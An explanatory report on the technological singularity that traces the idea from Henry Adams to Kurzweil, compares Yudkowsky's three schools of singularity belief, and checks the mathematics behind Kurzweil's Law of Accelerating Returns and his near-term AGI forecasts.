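# The Technological Singularity as a Belief: The Law of Accelerating Returns and the Expectation of Near-Term AGI

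## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast or so profound that present-day humans could not follow or predict it. The idea is more than a century old, and for most of that time it was confined to a few historians, mathematicians and science-fiction writers. It now has believers at the top of the AI industry. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". He framed this as agreement with "the SF crowd", meaning San Francisco's technology scene, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026).

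In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) reports that Altman expects the next generation of AI models to invent things that nobody could have invented before, with examples ranging from computer chips to space elevators. Altman worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own more capable successors. He described himself as a natural-born accelerationist, but he wants common limits on how fast and how far this process goes because he isn't very confident that it would turn out well for people. He gave no date for the singularity and told his hosts that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

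Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", which could be far fewer than nearly all. A system might meet their definition years before it met the stricter one, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could still give different dates for AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

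An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally given as a probability distribution rather than a single year. Someone might put 10% on AGI by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060, with the remaining 20% on later or never. People often quote only the median, here 2035, which hides how unsure the forecaster is.

A person can expect AGI without expecting a singularity. Machines could match people at nearly everything and speed up research somewhat, and people could still follow what was happening in the world. In this report, an adherent is someone who believes that a technological singularity is coming, whatever their reasons.

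### Three claims that share a word

In a short essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted believers in the singularity into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

The school he called Accelerating Change starts from the observation that better tools help people make better tools, so technological change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones (growth by a constant factor in each unit of time), so people can predict with fair precision when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

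The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributed to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once something smarter than a human exists, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about a world run by superhuman minds. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess at its level.

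Another view is the intelligence explosion, which he held himself and credited to the British statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this view, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence rises to superhuman levels before it reaches any physical limit.

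Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This requires predicting what superhuman minds will do, which the strong horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after minds far faster than ours take over the research, when an intelligence explosion would speed it up.

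Kurzweil comes close to a pure belief in acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. He rejected the objection that nobody can see past the singularity, arguing that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards. He accepted a modest form of the feedback loop, in which enhanced scientists use their intelligence to become more intelligent still, but he still predicted when the results would arrive. A purer believer in acceleration could expect faster and faster progress under human direction, without the loop or any mind smarter than a human.

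Someone can also accept the horizon claim, that nobody today can say what smarter-than-human machines would do, while denying both acceleration and explosion. They might think that technological progress has been slowing for decades, that such machines will still arrive after a century of difficult work, and that they will find it as hard to improve themselves as people found it to build them.

Someone can believe in the explosion while denying that history has been accelerating and that a horizon prevents us from predicting what comes next. They might think that technology has advanced very slowly since 1970 but that one laboratory will eventually build a machine able to redesign itself, after which its intelligence will increase rapidly. If they also think that the machine will pursue whatever goals its builders gave it, they may feel able to predict the outcome in broad terms.

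Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Yudkowsky dismissed one that defines it as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. He complained that this is only a definition, with no argument for why that moment should matter.

In ordinary use, people mix these meanings, as the coverage of Altman's remark shows. Stanciuc explained the singularity as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it, while Sanders explained it as AI advancing so rapidly that it escapes human control and comprehension. Altman himself drew on two of the three schools. He spoke of recursive self-improvement, which is a newer name for the intelligence explosion. He also wants limits so that people can still "make good predictions about the future", which concerns the horizon, though he treats the horizon as something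 people could postpone by agreement. He thinks the limits need not be permanent because he expects people to get smarter.

### From Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

The idea of acceleration came first, decades before computers. The American historian Henry Adams set it out in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). He measured progress by the useful power the world got from coal, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because people burned more coal and partly because each ton yielded three or four times as much power by the end. He checked this rate against steamships. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamship, and halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he found accurate enough.

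Henry Adams acknowledged that he had no statistics for the years before 1800. He proposed a doubling time of fifty or perhaps twenty-five years for the eighteenth century, and said the exact period hardly mattered once one admitted the acceleration. He thought every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that one more generation of such growth "would require a new social mind".

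Five years later Adams put dates on it. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he divided the history of thought into phases. He supposed that thought moves in each phase at the square of its previous speed, so each phase lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last √300, about seventeen and a half years by his rounding, and end in 1917. A final "Ethereal" phase, named after the ether that physicists then thought carried light, would last about four years and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase ran to 2000 instead, the same calculation gave 20 years for the Electric Phase and about four and a half for the Ethereal, which moved the limit to about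 2025.

The arithmetic is arbitrary, since the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If Adams had counted in months, the Mechanical Phase would have lasted 3,600 months and the Electric Phase 60, ending in 1905, before he wrote. He also described the limit in less explosive terms than later readers suggest. Fisher and Severini say he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Adams used that phrase for the steepness of the twentieth century as a whole, and attached the dates to the point where thought reaches its limit. He left open what would follow. It might be a long stationary period, or it might be control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from worm to butterfly.

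The idea of a technological "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. After von Neumann died in February 1957, Ulam recalled the conversation in a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, they thought, human life could not go on in its familiar form. People now usually quote these as von Neumann's words, as Kurzweil did in 2001, but they are Ulam's paraphrase, and Ulam did not say which of them came up with the phrase. Both would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity, but it's unclear from Ulam's one sentence whether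 they meant the analogy that closely.

Neither Adams nor Ulam mentioned intelligent machines as the cause. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces that idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and to a 1959 paper by Good. The classic statement is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and presumably those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is docile enough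 to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument is that if someone builds the machine, the rest follows. This doesn't depend on coal output, the speed of computers or any other trend. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect the argument. Recent work has refined it. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and from one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software loop is the fastest because training a new model takes far less time than building a factory.

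Vinge connected Good's machine with the word "singularity". By his own later account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in a passage reproduced in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was partly describing a problem for science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, they now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. Vinge knew of the von Neumann conversation and thought the two ideas differed. He took von Neumann to mean ordinary technological progress carried to an extreme, whereas his own idea centered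 on technology creating something smarter than human.

Ten years on he gave a talk at a NASA symposium that became the movement's founding text. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that become intelligent in their own right
- large networks that "wake up", together with their users
- interfaces so close that the person using one counts as superhuman
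- biological improvement of the human brain

The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Largely because of that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

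This essay already contains much of the later debate. Vinge argued that if the singularity was possible at all, nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Altman's call for common limits can succeed only if Vinge was wrong about this. Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1993 might be short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of better hardware, so performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Vinge thought the result would be a golden age of very powerful gadgets, but also an end of progress.

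In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, on the schedule he had given in 1993. He also still held that people could not imagine what would follow it. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called events beyond the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Many enthusiasts disagreed. As he observed in 2010, they hoped that if people themselves grew smarter step by step, the singularity might be as easy to navigate as earlier technological revolutions. The thirty years of his original forecast ended in 2023, but its window runs to 2030.

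Kurzweil brought the belief to its largest audience through four books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than humans. Kurzweil later recalled that when he wrote it he found it hard to look beyond that event horizon, a position closer to Vinge's than the one he later took. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the date at 2045. Fisher and Severini describe it as extending the law back to the beginning of the universe and presenting the singularity as a merger of human and artificial intelligence. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both the 2045 date and his older forecast of human-level AI by 2029.

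### The argument in five steps

Adherents combine these ideas in many ways. The combination that leads from accelerating technology to an early date for AGI, and that owes most to Kurzweil, goes like this:

1. Technology grows exponentially or faster.
2. The growth will continue through any obstacle.
3. Such growth leads to a singularity.
4. AGI lies on the path to it.
5. So AGI is near.

Adams already held premise 1. Kurzweil added "or faster" because he thinks the growth rate is itself growing. Premise 2 is necessary because every particular technology eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil argues that a new one takes over each time. Premise 3 refers to the technological singularity, not the mathematical one, which is a finite date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Kurzweil said explicitly in 2001 that he was not predicting infinite growth.

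Adherents understand premise 4 in two ways. For Good and Vinge, a machine that outthinks people causes the singularity, and AGI is the last step before that machine. Kurzweil treats AGI as a milestone in a general acceleration, and he expects it in 2029, sixteen years before the singularity.

None of the first four premises contains a date, so the word "near" in the conclusion has to be justified separately. Adherents usually estimate a date by combining a rate of growth with a threshold. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, which would be between 2002 and 2032. That range is very close to the one he chose himself.

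People also hold these premises with different degrees of confidence. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers such as Vinge and Kurzweil, who see the transformation as inevitable, from "weak" ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Because the premises form a chain, doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together about 41%. Their probability that AGI is near could be higher, because AGI might arrive soon for reasons unrelated to this argument.

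## The Law of Accelerating Returns and its mathematical model

The first two premises, that technology grows exponentially or faster and that the growth will continue through any obstacle, come from Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns. Kurzweil published the essay of that name online on 7 March 2001. In it he applied the law to all evolution, from the first cells to the computer chip, and included a small mathematical model and a curve fitted to a century of calculating machines. He has restated the law several times since, and the versions are not entirely consistent.

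### How the law works

Kurzweil's argument starts with the feedback between one stage of evolution and the next. DNA gave living things a record of what had worked, and evolution's later experiments could build on it. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but engineers now use computers to work out many details of the next design.

This process builds up "order", which Kurzweil defined in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* as information that fits a purpose. Random noise has no order, and neither does an endlessly repeating pattern. Doubling a file of radiation readings from space adds data but no order, while a simple theory that ties together several separate ideas adds order and removes complexity. The purpose is survival for living things, and making money for a program that evolves stock market strategies. The definition has no unit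 of measurement, so nobody can directly check whether order has grown exponentially.

Kurzweil argues that the measurable "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially because innovations multiply each other's effects. If one engineer makes circuits run twice as fast and another makes them do three times as much work in each step, a computer that uses both improvements is six times as powerful.

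As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate rises. When the growth rate of an exponential also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the computer industry as an example. The industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s. By 2005 it had revenues of more than a trillion dollars, and its research budgets had grown comparably.

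Kurzweil treats biology and technology as one continuous process. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By 1000 AD a major technological change took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years. The feedback between stages might operate in both biology and technology, but the step about resources fits technology much better, because investors put more money into computing as it improves and natural selection has no equivalent process.

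### How one technology takes over from another

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean one technical approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on an integrated circuit. He accepts that every paradigm follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. But he thinks overall capability keeps growing exponentially, because a new paradigm takes over when the old one reaches its limit.

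His main evidence in the 2001 essay is a set of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He compared them by price-performance, meaning the computing speed that $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. He preferred this to counting transistors because it reflects every kind of improvement in a computer's design. It also let him include machines that people built before the transistor existed. He identified five paradigms:

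- electromechanical calculators, like those of the 1890 US census
- computers built from relays, such as a British codebreaking machine of the Second World War
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election
- computers built from separate transistors, which engineers used in the first space launches
- integrated circuits, the paradigm that Moore's law describes

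Kurzweil concluded from his plot of the 49 machines that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The yearly doubling agrees with his account of Moore's law, in which a chip held twice as many transistors every two years and ran twice as fast because the electrons had less distance to travel. Together these gave a fourfold gain in two years.

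According to Kurzweil, as a paradigm matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money goes into finding one. By the time the old paradigm nears its limit, the replacement is usually already working in some niche. For example, in the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

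He expected the same thing to happen to the integrated circuit. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. The sixth paradigm would be computing in three dimensions. Chips were flat, whereas the brain gets its power from a huge number of slow connections working at once in three dimensions. His candidates for the new paradigm included stacked silicon, optical computing, DNA computing and carbon nanotubes. He calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

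Four successful transitions between paradigms are decent evidence that a fifth will happen, though they all come from one industry. But for growth to be exponential, each new paradigm also has to raise the limit by roughly the same multiple and arrive on time. If each paradigm allows a thousandfold improvement and lasts twenty years, the series improves a thousandfold every twenty years. If each adds only a fixed amount, the series grows linearly, and if one arrives thirty years late, growth stops for thirty years. Kurzweil gives a good reason why people look for a replacement when a technology matures, but this doesn't explain why one should be physically possible or why it should be so much better.

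### Why the growth isn't supposed to run out

A common objection to extrapolating exponential growth is that such growth always runs out of resources. Kurzweil gives the example of a species that finds a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia. Its numbers grow exponentially until food and space run short.

Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process depends on two "relatively unbounded" resources: its own growing order, which supplies better tools at every stage, and the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies new options. In biology, new options come from mutations and changing environments, and in technology, from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but according to his models, nobody will approach that limit this century, and it will become an issue within a couple of centuries.

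This reply is weak because the rabbits had both of these resources. Millions of years of evolution had refined their bodies, and they had plenty of mutation, but they still ran out of food. Making chips takes energy, factories and skilled engineers, and any of these could become scarce long before human ingenuity does. Kurzweil must also claim that better technology always lowers the cost of these inputs faster than growth uses them up. That may have been true of computing in the twentieth century, but it's an observation about costs and doesn't follow from the nature of evolution.

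Kurzweil doesn't expect people to stop the growth deliberately either. In *celebrating* (2020), a reissue of older essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he compared ethical disputes about technology to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. He thinks human-level machines will come from thousands of small steps, each just the next generation of some company's products, and that a company that refused to take them would go out of business. Vinge made much the same argument about countries.

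### The linear view and the exponential view

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that change will continue at its recent pace. He calls this the "intuitive linear view" and contrasts it with the "historical exponential view". The mistake is easy to make because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so change over the last few years seems steady.

*The Six Epochs* illustrates this with the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace the whole genome would have taken ten thousand years, so many doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen. But if output doubles every year, the total passes 100% during the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

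Kurzweil also gives the example of a 2003 conference where James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that this already worked in mice and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years, but they weren't. The weight-loss drugs that later became popular work largely by reducing appetite. Exponential improvement in the tools of biology doesn't mean that any particular treatment will arrive on an exponential schedule.

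Kurzweil also warns against expecting too much from exponential growth. During the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000, investors noticed this growth and bid up share prices far beyond what even it could justify.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that people will see about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the year-2000 rate. He gets it by assuming that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which is much slower than the yearly doubling he reports for computing power.

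The arithmetic can be reconstructed by assuming that the world makes one year of progress per year in 2000 and that this rate doubles every decade. The rate then reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting every year in a decade at the rate reached at the decade's end gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. This method also reproduces Kurzweil's claim that a century of progress will take only 25 years: 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and another 40 in the next five years, at a rate of 8. In *Escape velocity*, Brand summarized one of Kurzweil's talks as saying that the next 90 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000, which is close to the 10,220 years of progress that this method gives.

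This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total for a century is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which equals (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. The first 25 years contain 67 years of progress, and a century's worth takes about 30 years. So on Kurzweil's own assumption, his figures are too high by 39% for the century and 49% for the 25 years.

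The error hardly affects his broader point. Looking back from 2000, the closing-rate method gives 20 years of progress for the whole twentieth century, and smooth growth gives about 14. Either way, the twenty-first century gets 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, close to the "thousand times" that Kurzweil usually quotes. (He put the twentieth century at 25 years in 2001 and at 20 in 2005. The 2020 collection contains both numbers.)

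He also wrote in 2005 that another twenty years of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, took Kurzweil to mean that these periods keep halving, and found the result absurd. If they did, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, the first two periods last about 12.5 and 6.5 years, and the next two about 4.5 and 3.4. Progress never becomes infinite, because the periods shrink too slowly for their total to stay below any fixed limit.

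A more serious problem is that it's unclear what "progress" means in the claim of 20,000 years of progress. CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calculates that the claim implies growth of about 7% a year. It takes "progress" to mean something like the advancement of human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and on that basis concludes that Kurzweil must be "wildly wrong". Kurzweil talks about the rate of paradigm shifts, but there's no agreed way to count them or to say how much progress each one represents. The 20,000 figure is therefore a dramatic restatement of the assumption that progress doubles every decade, not a measurement, and it's very sensitive to that assumption. If progress doubles every twenty years instead, smooth growth gives about 900 years of progress in the century.

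### The mathematical model

Kurzweil's model applies the law to computing, where he does have measurements. V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. C1 and C2 are constants. He assumes that:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

In words, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Kurzweil calls it conservative to make power merely proportional to knowledge, since real innovations multiply. Putting the two equations together gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, so knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. The solution is an ordinary exponential, in which W0 is the knowledge at the start:

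W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t)

This can't be the whole story for Kurzweil, because the doubling time of an ordinary exponential never changes, and his data show it falling from three years to one. He therefore adds N, the spending on computing, which grows exponentially at a rate k. People now gain knowledge at a rate proportional to N·V. If c stands for all the constants together:

dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c·e^(kt), which is itself growing exponentially. Solving the equation gives:

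W = W0·exp[(c/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, and so is V, which is proportional to W. If knowledge starts out growing at 10% a year, it multiplies by about 22,000 in a century with constant spending, and by about 75 trillion if spending grows by 2% a year. In both cases knowledge is finite at every date, but that doesn't settle whether such growth could count as a singularity.

The 2001 essay sets up these equations correctly but prints the wrong solution. Its final formula is V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). The exponents multiply, so this reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises linearly, while a double exponential's rises exponentially. The printed formula would apply if spending on computing rose by the same amount every year. Kurzweil corrected it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*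 (2005). The error doesn't affect his projections, which come from a separate curve that is a double exponential.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives a double exponential without assuming any growth in spending. He supposes that knowledge works like a network in which each user's benefit is proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, so the total value of a network with n users is proportional to n·log n. Adding a term of this kind to the growth of knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, whose solution is again a double exponential.

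The model shows how the feedback could produce the growth Kurzweil describes, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that more computing power brings proportionally more discoveries. If discoveries instead get harder to find, people might need four times the computing power to make them twice as fast. With constant spending, knowledge would then grow roughly with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. Better computers would still help people build better computers, so feedback alone doesn't establish exponential growth.

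### The fitted curve

To make projections, Kurzweil fitted this curve to his twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent is −5 in 1900 and 9.4 in 2000. The table lists the curve's values for several years and the doubling times calculated from its slope.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
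| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14.5 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 10.9 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7.9 months |
| 2100 | 2.3 × 10^58 | 4.3 months |

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and in 2005 he put it at 10^16. With either estimate, $1,000 on the curve buys the computing capacity of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains, his round number for the human race, around 2049. Doubling or halving the estimate moves these dates by less than a year.

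The double exponential brings the later date forward much more than the earlier one. If growth had stayed at the curve's rate for 2000, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2026 instead of 2023, and 10^26 in about 2066 instead of 2049.

The curve also conflicts with Kurzweil's explanation of it. It has the same form as the solution of his model, so its parameters give k, the growth rate of spending on computing, as ln(3.4)/100, or about 1.2% a year. At that rate, spending would have grown only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. But Kurzweil himself describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects to a trillion dollars in about sixty years. Either extra spending speeds up progress much less than the model assumes, or something else shortened the doubling times. The curve may still describe the machines well, but it doesn't support the idea that rising investment produced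 the acceleration in the way he suggests.

The formula also can't hold until 2100, despite Kurzweil's statement that his models don't reach physical limits this century. Quantum mechanics limits a kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, even if all of its energy goes into computing. To reach the curve's value for 2100, $1,000 would have to buy more than 40,000 tonnes of matter computing at that limit. The dates Kurzweil takes from the curve stop at 2059, long before this becomes a problem.

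It's also unclear which type of calculation the curve counts. Kurzweil noted that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the type that neural networks perform, because he expected it to dominate in the long run. He thought it would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation, a difference worth about six years of progress. If so, $1,000 of conventional computing would reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2029 rather than 2023. But the formula has no hundredfold jump at 2000, where the definition changes, so it's hard to tell how he applied the adjustment. Anyone testing the curve against real computers has to decide which type of calculation to count, and the choice can change the result by a factor of 100.

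The 2005 book isn't consistent about the projections either. Its appendix repeats the curve, which reaches 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, cites a passage in the book's main text that puts the same level in the early 2030s. That is closer to 2030, the date implied by steady growth at the 2000 rate.

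### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil stated the law more narrowly, as a claim about the cost of information technology. He wrote that information technologies such as computing get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage. He still placed this within a history of the universe that runs from atoms through brains to machines. He also still claimed that paradigms succeed one another, and he expected the trend to continue after transistors reach their physical limits.

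According to the Cato Institute's review of the book, Kurzweil also credits the law with improvements in nearly every aspect of human life, including falling extreme poverty and rising literacy. These claims are much looser than one about the price of computing, since poverty and literacy also depend on governments, trade and schools.

Kurzweil described the price-performance of computers from 1939 to 2023 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. This indicates ordinary exponential growth, since double exponential growth would curve upwards. He gave the current doubling time as about sixteen months, longer than the one year he had reported in 2001 and 2005. On his 2001 curve, the doubling time would have fallen to eleven months by 2023.

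He wrote that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation, and that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". That gain matches a doubling every sixteen months, but the 2001 curve rises about 220,000-fold over the same eighteen years, roughly twenty times as much. If the computers of 2005 were on the curve, those of 2023 had reached only its level for 2019.

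## Does accelerating growth imply a singularity?

Premise 3 of the argument is that growth which is exponential or faster leads to a singularity. In the mathematical sense, whether it does depends on how much faster than exponential the growth is. One equation covers most of the cases:

dA/dt = k·A^r

A simple model of technological growth is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of technology, however measured, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. If r = 1, the solution is the exponential A0·e^(kt), where A0 is the starting level. If r is below 1, as it may be when discoveries get harder to find, growth is slower than exponential.

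If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a constant factor. The doubling times then form a series like 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which has a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at:

t* = 1/((r − 1)·k·A0^(r−1))

That date is the mathematical singularity. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so growth begins at 10% a year. With r = 2, A becomes infinite in year 10. With r = 1.1, it does so in year 100, with the first doubling taking 6.7 years and each later one taking 6.7% less time than the last. With r = 1.01, the date is year 1,000, and with r = 1, A never becomes infinite. When r is close to 1, a tiny error in measuring it can therefore produce a singularity date where there should be none.

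### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil wrote in *The Six Epochs* that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. The accompanying graph shows a nearly flat line that bends sharply upwards at a point marked as the knee.

An exponential curve has no knee, or point at which growth suddenly takes off. It grows at the same percentage rate everywhere, so shifting it in time has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a graph of the first ten years, the vertical axis reaches about 1,000 and the line seems to bend upwards around year 7. On a graph of the first twenty years, the axis reaches about a million, the whole of the first graph fits into the bottom thousandth of the height, and the bend appears around year 17. On any such graph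 that ends at the present, the knee therefore appears to be very recent.

One part of an exponential curve can still matter more than another if the growth reaches some external threshold. Kurzweil gives the example of a lake owner whose lily pads double every few days. He goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered the lake and killed his fish. The pads grew at the same rate throughout, but the last week was different from the months before because the lake had a limited size. The equivalent for technology would be a threshold such as the computing capacity of a human brain, so anyone who predicts a date for the singularity has to defend their choice of threshold.

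Unlike the doubling time of an ordinary exponential, that of a double exponential keeps falling toward zero, but it can fall slowly. On the curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001, the doubling time for computing is still 8.3 months in 2045, which is far from the "essentially vertical" growth he expected before the middle of the century.

### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined what kind of feedback would produce a true infinity. He used the two quantities that Kurzweil would use two years later, world knowledge W and computing power V, but assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people do all the research without help from computers, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, W grows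 at a rate proportional to V, and V becomes infinite at a finite date. In the case he considered most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Growth then looks like Moore's law at first but still ends in a singularity.

Moravec thought his assumption was "surely too optimistic", because much new knowledge only makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge may itself take more computing. So he weakened the assumption to see when the singularity would disappear. It remained with V = e^√W, and even with V = W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. It disappeared with V = W, the relationship in Kurzweil's model.

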